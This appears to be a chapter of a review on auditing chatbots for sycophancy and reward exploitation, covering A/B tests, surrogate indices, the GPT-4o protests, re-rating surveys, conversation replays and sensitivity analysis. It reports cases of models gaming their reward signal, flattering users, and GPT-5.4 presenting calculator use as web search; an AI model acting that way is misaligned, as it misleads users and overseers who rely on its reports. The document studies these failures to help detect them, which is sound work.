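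Live tests are good at exposing a model that has exploited its reward model. The twelfth version of Meta's characters beat its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, as scored by the reward model, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. It won on only 43.7% of internal prompts. In the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward model, and they now aim for a win rate of about 60%. Real users' behaviour provided an independent check here, but a model that exploits the users themselves needs a different check.

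### Worse search results, better metrics

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a well-known case of metrics improving while quality fell. During an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a bug gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the advertisements looked more relevant beside the bad results.

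Both measures were close to what Bing's executives cared about, since their main long-term goals were the company's share of all queries and its revenue per search. To see what had gone wrong, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test fixes the number of users, so total queries depend on sessions per user and queries per session. Suppose each user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20. If a bug raises queries per session to 2.3 but drives some people away, so that sessions per user fall to 9.6, total queries still rise by 10%. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's criterion, reasoning that satisfied people come back. Queries per session is harder to use, because a fall can mean that people found the answer quickly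 or that they gave up.

Strictly speaking, the bug did not exploit any raters, since nobody approved of the results. The mistake would have been an analyst's, in reading users' effort as approval. A company that counts messages to a chatbot can make the same mistake when users have to rephrase a question. It also can't simply copy Bing's solution, because people return to chatbots that flatter them too.

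### Chatbots tuned to keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports live tests of a chatbot built on a 6-billion-parameter model. The chatbot drafted four responses to each message, and a small reward model chose which one the user saw. In one test, the company gave each of three groups of new users a different reward model for 30 days and compared them with a group that had none.

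| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests to regenerate a response | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another response | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points. A company that judged the versions by conversation length would have chosen the first, which did least to bring people back. So two measures of engagement can rank the same versions differently even when random assignment makes both comparisons fair.

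Neither measure shows whether the conversations were good for the people who had them. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer and return more often when they find the responses captivating. That is probably true, but people would also do so if the responses flattered them. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper about Chai's chatbots, notes that retention may not match what the company wants to measure, and adds time spent per visiting user, which is also a measure of engagement. The tests are good evidence that the reward models made people use the app more, but they don't show whether any users were exploited.

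Engagement also depends on factors other than what the chatbot writes. When the company added an artificial delay, conversations became 3% shorter with a one-second delay and 6% shorter with a two-second delay. A version could therefore look more engaging just because it is faster.

### Holdout groups and surrogate outcomes

Most A/B tests last days or weeks, which is too short for the effects of many bad decisions to appear. One remedy is a long-run holdout, a randomly chosen group that keeps the old product while everyone else gets the changes. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of tests and use holdouts to measure their combined effect. The study used one such group, which saw no ads, for a nine-year experiment on how ads affect users' welfare. The long period mattered because people can take a while to adjust their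 behaviour.

A holdout from an AI assistant's updates would be harder to maintain. The company would have to keep an old model running, and people in the holdout would hear about the new one from other users. The comparison would also measure the combined effect of every change since the holdout began, so it could show that a year of updates had made people more dependent on the assistant, but not which update was responsible.

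The wait can matter in search advertising. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) warns that the effect Google measures during a test does not always predict the final one, after users have changed their behaviour. A blog post about the paper, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), gives the example of showing more ads, which raises revenue at first. But the average ad gets worse, so people learn to ignore ads and some leave. According to the post, Google cut advertising on mobile devices by half because of this work.

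Companies that cannot wait to measure a long-term effect often predict it from short-term measures, called surrogates. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, defines a surrogate index as a prediction of the long-run outcome from surrogates and other information about users. The simplest kind, an autosurrogate, uses the early effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to predict the later effect on the same metric.

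*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind the standard method, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once the analyst knows the short-term measures, knowing which version a user had doesn't help predict the long-term outcome. Comparability means that the relationship between the short-term measures and the long-term outcome is the same in the new experiment as in the older data.

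Suppose that in past tests each extra percentage point of thumbs-up went with half a point more retention a year later. A new version raises thumbs-up by 4 points, so the index predicts a gain of 2 points in retention. But the extra approval came from flattery, and bad decisions based on that flattery drive away 3% of users by another route:

actual effect = 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1 point

Surrogacy fails here because the version affects retention in a way thumbs ratings do not capture. Exploitation often causes this, since it raises approval without the help that used to accompany it. An index fitted to versions that won approval by being useful will overrate a flattering version.

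Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked autosurrogates against 200 A/B tests at Netflix with 1,098 test arms. Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days about 95% of the time, but 14 days of data were enough to identify only 65% to 79% of the tests that looked worth launching after 63 days. Overall agreement can easily be high when most changes do nothing. If only 10% of changes had a detectable effect, an analyst who always answered "no effect" would be right 90% of the time.

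The Netflix result is encouraging for predicting a metric from its own early values. It is much less relevant to whether early approval predicts welfare. A company that chooses retention as its long-term outcome will not learn whether approval predicts welfare, even if it can predict retention perfectly.

### Version changes without random assignment

Often nobody outside a company knows about its A/B tests, and the only visible event is a release. The simplest analysis compares ratings before and after it. Say thumbs-up rise from 70% to 76%. If they also rise from 71% to 75% among people whose model did not change, the release gets credit only for the difference:

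(76 − 70) − (75 − 71) = 2 points

This calculation assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the release. That is doubtful if one group is ordinary ChatGPT users and the other is businesses that chose to stay on an old version.

An interrupted time series uses many dates instead of two. The analyst fits a trend to the period before the release and estimates how far the series departs from it afterwards:

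rating on day t = a + b × t + c × after + d × (t − release day) × after

The variable "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on, so c measures a jump at the release and d measures a change in slope. A jump on release day is more convincing evidence that the release caused the change, because few other causes begin on that day. A rise that continues for months, like the one in Claude's feedback during 2025, is harder to attribute to a release.

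*Large Language Lovers* (2026) applied this design to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum about AI partners, using daily measures of the forum's mood and topics around the launch of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, so a jump in the series could reflect dislike of the new model, grief for the old one or anger at losing the choice. A longer series would not separate these causes.

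Companies sometimes release a change in phases. If the order is unrelated to who the users are, each phase works like a small A/B test. Mistral, a French AI company, began moving its chatbot's users to a new interface in phases on September 14, 2026. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers were repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions when their account moved two weeks later. The chatbot's average score for presidential actions dropped from 3.20 to 2.50 in a single step, and its comments grew from about 31 characters to 90.

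Because the prompts were fixed, a change in users can't explain the difference. But Mistral may also have changed the model, its instructions or its settings, and it does not state which model the new interface uses. A second account that moved to the new interface on a different date would have helped to rule out causes that affected all users at once.

When the model changes, real users' conversations change as well. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people in the WildChat logs who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. By their last sessions with GPT-3.5, they had settled into similar ways of phrasing their messages. With GPT-4, their wording became much more varied, about as varied as a newcomer's. A before-and-after comparison of their ratings would therefore mix the effect of GPT-4 with the effect of trying something new. Random assignment wouldn't remove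 the novelty effect, since only the test group has something new to try.

Users can also leave. If 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 of the other 300 quit after an update, the satisfied share rises from 70% to 87.5% even though no one has become happier. News coverage can raise or lower ratings. After the April 2025 screenshots of ChatGPT's flattery, users who had never thought about it probably began to look for it, and some may have clicked thumbs-down on praise they would previously have enjoyed.

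Auditors may not know when a model change happened. In late September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected. An auditor who compared GPT-4o users with GPT-5 users that autumn would have misclassified some people, particularly in the emotional conversations where sycophancy matters most.

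### Sycophancy measured around GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains a rare measurement of sycophancy on live traffic. In early A/B tests, the company graded a random sample of responses from GPT-4o and from gpt-5-main, the faster of GPT-5's two main models. Sycophancy was less common with gpt-5-main, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

The live figures are close to the 64% drop in OpenAI's targeted tests, where the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. The slower gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. Those tests used a fixed set of messages chosen because they might draw a bad response, so the agreement with the live figures makes it less likely that gpt-5-main behaved well only on the test set.

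However, the two measurements may share a weakness. OpenAI had graded responses for sycophancy while training GPT-5 and used the scores as a reward. If it used a similar grader for the evaluation, the model may partly have learned to avoid what the grader detects. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* provides some independent support, since GPT-5 also had lower flattery scores there. But the grader in that study still flagged at least one sycophantic behaviour in almost every turn of GPT-5's conversations, so how much sycophancy remains depends heavily on the definition.

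OpenAI published the live results only as relative changes, so a fall of 75% could be from 20% of responses to 5%, or from 2% to 0.5%. The card gives no sample size for them and does not report how the same users rated the two models. With those ratings, an auditor could see whether approval fell along with sycophancy. A drop would not prove that the earlier approval was unearned, because GPT-5 differed in many other ways, but it would show the pressure OpenAI faced to bring the flattery back.

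OpenAI also found that, on prompts representative of ChatGPT's traffic, gpt-5-main gave 44% fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o. The grader agreed with human checkers 75% of the time, so the exact figure is uncertain. Measured quality rose, but many GPT-4o users visibly objected and wanted the old model back, which is the reverse of the Bing result.

Later updates had narrower aims. In an October 2025 addendum to the system card, OpenAI compared the August 15 default model with an October 3 update designed to recognise distress better. It reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. This category is broader than sycophancy.

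OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal. In the announcement, which a user of the company's forum quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. If those tests were right, the update was a useful natural experiment, because a recovery in approval would suggest that users had missed the warm tone more than the agreement. The announcement includes no figures on approval or sycophancy.

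### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it within days, and retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Both the removal and the retirement set off protests under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work and similar tasks, and 6% did both. More than half fitted none of the study's ten categories.

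*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Yiwen Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted the reasons people gave, with up to two per post. Of the 22,879 posts with a clear reason, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement, while 29% appealed to users' rights.

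These figures describe campaigners, who are a small and unusual group. The posts in Lai's data came from 381 accounts, and the 6,270 accounts in Wu's data posted about ten times each. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag.

The posts are still evidence about preference, because people made an effort to get the model back after trying its successor. But some of their anger was probably about the way OpenAI made the change. In Lai's data, 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Removing a less flattering model without warning might have provoked the same anger.

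Attachment can also reflect a genuine preference, since people can want GPT-4o's company while knowing that it flatters them. To tell these people apart from those it had misled, a researcher would have to ask users again after some months without it, and ideally also measure how they were doing.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the common complaint that the newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations through three OpenAI models, five times each, and had a language model score all 2,100 responses. The average empathy scores of GPT-4o (8.73 out of 10) and GPT-5-mini (8.83) did not differ significantly. GPT-5-mini scored higher on detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower on safe advice (9.28 against 9.70), because it was more willing to give advice that should come from a professional.

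Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this shift in safety for a loss of empathy, but their study is too indirect to establish this. GPT-5-mini is a small model that ChatGPT switches to when people reach their usage limits, so it was not the main replacement for GPT-4o. All the empathy scores were near the top of the scale, where differences are hard to detect, and they came from the company's own assessment product. Users may also have missed qualities that a clinical definition of empathy leaves out, such as playfulness. The crisis scores still show how approval and safety could diverge. In one conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

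Users of companion apps had reacted similarly before. Lai summarises a study in which Replika users experienced the 2023 removal of erotic role-play as the death of their companion. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service and others grieved for it as they would for a person. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which Replika users rated their relationship with the app above most of their human relationships, and felt loss and betrayal after an abrupt update.

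These studies are strong evidence that the attachment is real and that withdrawing a companion can hurt people, but weak evidence about whether the companion had been good for them, because people also grieve when a bad relationship ends. A company that keeps a harmful model to spare its users that distress may only delay it until more users are attached.

### What outsiders can compare

Anyone can send the same prompts to two dated versions of a model and compare how often each endorses a false claim. This needs no user data and can show that an update changed the model's behaviour, but it works only while the company keeps both versions available. OpenAI's most recent dated version of GPT-4o is from November 2024, according to Wu. In February 2026, the company withdrew the API model that had followed ChatGPT's later updates. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the GPT-4o that people used in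 2025, including the version that OpenAI rolled back.

A model's name without a date does not reliably indicate how the model behaves. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both behaved very differently in early October 2025 than in mid-August, through the same API and under the same names. Testing the chat product directly avoids some of these problems, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* could not test the automatic switching between models at scale. For a before-and-after comparison, an outsider must start collecting answers before anyone knows that a change is coming, as the Mistral study did by luck.

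Public posts can add the date and direction of users' reactions, though only from people who choose to post. Measuring ordinary users' approval requires company records of which accounts had which version and when, who was eligible to rate, and what they clicked. OpenAI presumably had most of these records for its GPT-5 tests, in which it also graded a sample of live responses for sycophancy. Joining the records to those grades would show whether each version's sycophantic responses received more approval than its other responses. Outsiders cannot make this comparison from published figures.

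## Ways to make an audit more informative

Suppose a company joins its ratings to its sycophancy grades and finds that flattering answers get more thumbs-up. The gap could still come from which users chose to rate, what they had asked, or what they did not yet know. An auditor can collect a little new data to test each explanation.

### Asking a random sample of users

Thumbs data come from users who chose to give a rating. A company can instead pick conversations at random and ask those users what they thought. Google has long run surveys inside its products. *HaTS*, Müller and Sedley's 2014 account of its Happiness Tracking Surveys, gives advice on choosing and inviting the sample.

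Asking people to rate randomly chosen items can produce very different ratings from letting them choose what to rate. Listeners to Yahoo's online radio service normally rated songs when they felt like it. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked each participant to rate ten randomly chosen songs, then compared the answers of 5,400 people with the ratings they had given voluntarily. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer in the random sample. When people happened to rate a song they had rated before, the two ratings mostly agreed, so they had not simply become harsher. About 65% also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

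The difference is probably smaller for chatbots. Yahoo's listeners could influence which songs they heard, so their voluntary ratings left out much of the music they disliked. A random sample of conversations contains only ones that users actually had.

People can ignore an invitation too. If 40% of invited users answer and 70% of those approve, true approval lies between 28% and 88%. That 60-point range is wide, but much narrower than the 98-point range that remains when only 2% of users give a rating. The company could then offer a payment to a random tenth of those who did not answer. If 80% of them respond, their answers can represent most of the users who ignored the invitation. Apart from sampling error, this leaves the views of 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of invited users unknown.

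A random sample also makes the ordinary thumbs data more useful, because it shows how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users each are to click. Morandi and Viswanathan had to assume these rates in their simulations. Correcting for the assumed rates improved the estimate when dissatisfied users were much more likely to click. When both groups clicked equally often, the plain average was off by 2.5 points and the "corrected" estimate by 12.5.

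Inviting ratings at random can reveal when a gap comes only from which users choose to rate, as in the third invented world. It doesn't help detect deception, because a misled user will approve of the answer whether or not the company asks for a rating.

### Asking again after the outcome

The company can separate momentary from considered approval by asking the same users twice, as the browser extension BITE did. Here is a hypothetical result for users who received agreeable or corrective answers.

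| Out of every 100 users | Agreeable answers | Corrective answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approve at first | 80 | 60 |
| Later withdraw their approval | 32 | 12 |
| Later come to approve | 7 | 10 |
| Approve after the outcome | 55 | 58 |

Approval falls by 25 points for agreeable answers and by 2 for corrective ones, so the excess fall is 23 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that lowers all later ratings equally, such as boredom with the survey. The remaining 23 points are approval that agreeable answers received at first and lost once users knew more, as we would expect if some of that approval came from exploitation.

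The auditor should follow everyone who gave a first rating, not just those who approved, because if everyone in the group approved at first, the approval rate can fall but can't rise.

### Other explanations for the fall

Some of the 23 points could come from inconsistency. If a fifth of users reversed their rating at random, approval would drop from 80% to 68% for agreeable answers and from 60% to 56% for corrective ones. Agreeable answers would then show an excess fall of 8 points only because their approval started higher.

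A product's lead can also shrink when the product is good for people. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, users of the goal-setting chatbot were initially 0.86 standard deviations more willing to recommend their experience than the control group. Two weeks later the difference was 0.32, although the chatbot had helped people make progress.

Bad luck could explain more of the fall, since sound advice sometimes turns out badly. If a market crash ruins many users' plans at once, a larger sample from the same months will not average out the bad luck. Users who were talked out of a plan often never learn how it would have gone, so they have less reason to change their minds. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues had the same imbalance, because only people who bought something learned anything new.

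Hindsight makes this worse, because people who know that a plan failed tend to think the assistant should have predicted the failure. To test for both problems, the company could show a random half of users the facts available at the time, such as local rents, without telling them the outcome. If their approval of agreeable answers falls as far as it does among users who know the outcome, neither luck nor hindsight is needed to explain the drop. This version is also closer to the definition of genuine preference.

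The table assumes that everyone answers the second survey. Suppose instead that 78% of users still approve of the agreeable answers, a fall of only 2 points, but many do not reply. The survey would show 55% approval if people who disapproved were 2.9 times as likely to reply as people who approved. An auditor can report this ratio and let readers judge whether it is plausible. Comparing the first ratings of those who replied and those who did not would help, though it cannot show whose opinion changed afterwards.

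Answering the first survey may also make people more critical when they answer the second. The company can check this by surveying some randomly chosen users only after the outcome.

### Replaying the same message

Re-rating still compares users who received agreement with other users who received a correction. Because the two groups may differ, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for collecting preference data through targeted interventions. One intervention requires no change to the live product. The auditor takes a logged conversation, stops at a user message, and has a model write a different answer to it. Judges can then compare two answers to the same message.

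OpenAI has already replayed conversations at scale for another purpose, to predict how often a new model would misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. When the frequency of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions from replays had the direction right 84% of the time.

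The replays' largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, a fault that could easily win unearned approval. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the replay system and the live product, not from changes in what users asked, so better engineering might fix them.

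Automated graders checked these replays for misbehaviour, but nobody said which answers they preferred. An audit of exploitation would need those preferences, and language models may be poor substitutes for users in providing them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they could use a user's feedback, but a model comparing the results often favoured the versions written without it.

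Human judges, by contrast, may prefer the less accurate answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested a version of GPT-5.4-mini instructed to put accuracy above agreement. Under pressure from a simulated user, this version was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version, but participants found it less satisfying and less trustworthy.

An auditor can test whether judges prefer the agreeable answer because they lack relevant facts by giving a random half of them a sheet of those facts. If 65% of the judges without the sheet prefer the agreeable answer, but only 40% of those with it do, the facts account for the difference, because the judges were assigned at random. The judges are still strangers with nothing at stake, so the result is stronger evidence about the answers than about how the original users would have felt.

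Replay is also much harder beyond a single answer, because the user would have replied differently to a different answer. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) has language models play the developers in recorded coding sessions. It tests them by having each write three consecutive replies and comparing these with the real developer's. Even a simulated developer that writes realistic replies may notice faults that a real one would miss, and an audit of exploitation depends on those faults.

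### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the suspected cause should have no effect. If an effect appears anyway, something else is probably producing it. Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology*, describe a study of older people in which flu vaccination seemed to reduce hospital admissions for flu after the flu season by 18%. It also seemed to reduce admissions for injuries by 17%, which a flu vaccine cannot do. The vaccinated people probably took better care of their health.

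For chatbot feedback, an auditor could use the rating that each user gave to an unrelated conversation a week earlier, which today's flattery cannot have raised. Suppose agreeable answers get 20 points more approval than corrective ones, but the users who received agreeable answers had also given 15 points more approval the week before. Most of the gap then probably comes from generous raters. The earlier conversation should be one with nothing to agree about, such as a translation request, because an assistant with memory may flatter the same person every time.

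Validity labels offer another control for the re-rating study. Exploitation should not make people withdraw their approval when the assistant agreed with a correct claim. If the excess fall is also 23 points for those users, bad luck or hindsight is a more likely cause than exploitation. The auditor would first have to correct for classifier error, since some of the claims labelled correct will be wrong.

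Shi and colleagues stress that a control has to share the bias the researcher is worried about. Whether a user's account number is even, for example, is unrelated to both flattery and generosity, so that control would look reassuring however biased the ratings were. The control outcome also must not be too rare, or the study will lack the power to detect the bias.

### The strength of a hidden confounder

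Some differences between users will remain unmeasured. In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor calculates how strong such a difference would have to be to explain the result away. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, explain a common measure called the E-value. If RR is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other, and is above 1, then

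E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the re-rating example, 32 of the 80 users (40%) who first approved of an agreeable answer later withdrew their approval, compared with 12 of 60 (20%) for corrective answers. RR is therefore 2, and the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4.

Suppose the hidden trait is a taste for risky plans. It could explain the whole difference if, after the auditor's adjustments, it were 3.4 times as common among the approving users who received agreement and made people 3.4 times as likely to withdraw their approval. If one ratio is larger, the other can be smaller. A trait that made withdrawal six times as likely would need to be only 2.5 times as common.

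The auditor should repeat the calculation for the weakest effect consistent with the data, which is the lower limit of the 95% interval for RR. With 1,000 users in each group, that limit is about 1.67, which has an E-value of 2.7.

Whether 3.4 is a lot depends on how strong the known influences are. If the topic of the conversation, measured in the same way, had ratios of only 1.5, an unmeasured trait with ratios of 3.4 would be hard to believe. Inoue and colleagues make a similar comparison in an example about low income and death, using a related measure. They find that the association would survive a hidden confounder three times as strong as sex.

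A high E-value only addresses differences between the users who received each kind of answer, so an audit needs separate checks for lost respondents and hindsight.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

An auditor with three graders, two follow-up dates and three ways of handling missing replies can get 18 different results from one re-rating study. Someone who hopes to find exploitation, or to find none, can easily pick the result that suits them. The auditor should therefore choose the main analysis and state how large an effect would count as a sign of exploitation before seeing the data, then publish the other 17 results too, much as Rahman and colleagues did with their 88 specifications.

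Stating a prediction also guards against finding every result obvious afterwards. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* asked 249 researchers how chatbot advice would affect people's choices in 30 tasks. About 82% predicted that it would push people further in the direction they were already leaning. In the 1,500-person experiment, the advice on average pulled people away from their initial leaning, even though the chatbot was measurably sycophantic.

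Some AI researchers have recently stated their predictions in advance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions about strained raters, with thresholds for the size of each effect, and note which ones need a company's private data to test. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI registered three hypotheses about their replays. One was that replays would predict misbehaviour better than assuming the new model would behave like the last one. They reported that the results did not support this hypothesis. They fixed their predictions before looking at the live results but had changed their method after the model's release, so the test was not quite a forecast.

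### Who can run these checks

Only the company can invite a random sample of all its users, see which version each of them had, and link a rating to a conversation, though it may choose not to keep that link. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes asks users how a session is going, and Anthropic records only the rating, not the transcript. This protects developers' code but prevents an auditor from checking whether a satisfied developer had missed a fault. Anthropic does keep transcripts that users send with a separate feedback command, but those users are a self-selected sample.

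Organisations that buy an assistant for their staff can run some surveys without the developer's help. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes a feature, still in beta, that lets administrators ask chosen users short questions inside Claude and see the aggregated answers. A hospital could ask staff about the same week's advice twice, a month apart. But it could not tell which answers came from people Claude had agreed with, and staff may be reluctant to tell their employer that they followed bad advice.

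Outsiders can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. Their estimated rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and the estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. That is enough to detect a large change but not a subtle one. Most outsiders also have to use the API, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* suggests its answers may differ from those in the chat product.

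Researchers can also recruit their own users. Jain and colleagues offered each student a $75 gift card for two weeks of conversations and a survey. At that price, 1,000 participants would cost $75,000, and the researchers would have the conversations, the ratings and permission to question participants again later. They could also assign agreeable and corrective answers at random, which would turn the audit into an experiment. But participants, like WildChat's users, may avoid sensitive subjects.

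It would be better if outsiders wrote the analysis and the company ran it on linked records and released only the totals. Anthropic's work with outside research groups in 2026 was similar but did not link conversations from the same user. Linking creates a real privacy risk, because a person is easier to identify from two conversations months apart than from either one alone. The company could reduce that risk by asking for consent, storing the linking key separately from the text, and deleting the key after the second rating.

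Replay raises a different privacy problem when people judge the answers, because they have to read what the user wrote. For its replays, OpenAI removed identifying details automatically, used automated graders and published only aggregate results. It also excluded temporary chats and users who had not allowed their data to be used to improve its models. These exclusions respect people's choices, but they may remove many of the conversations about health, money or relationships in which a misleading answer would do the most harm.
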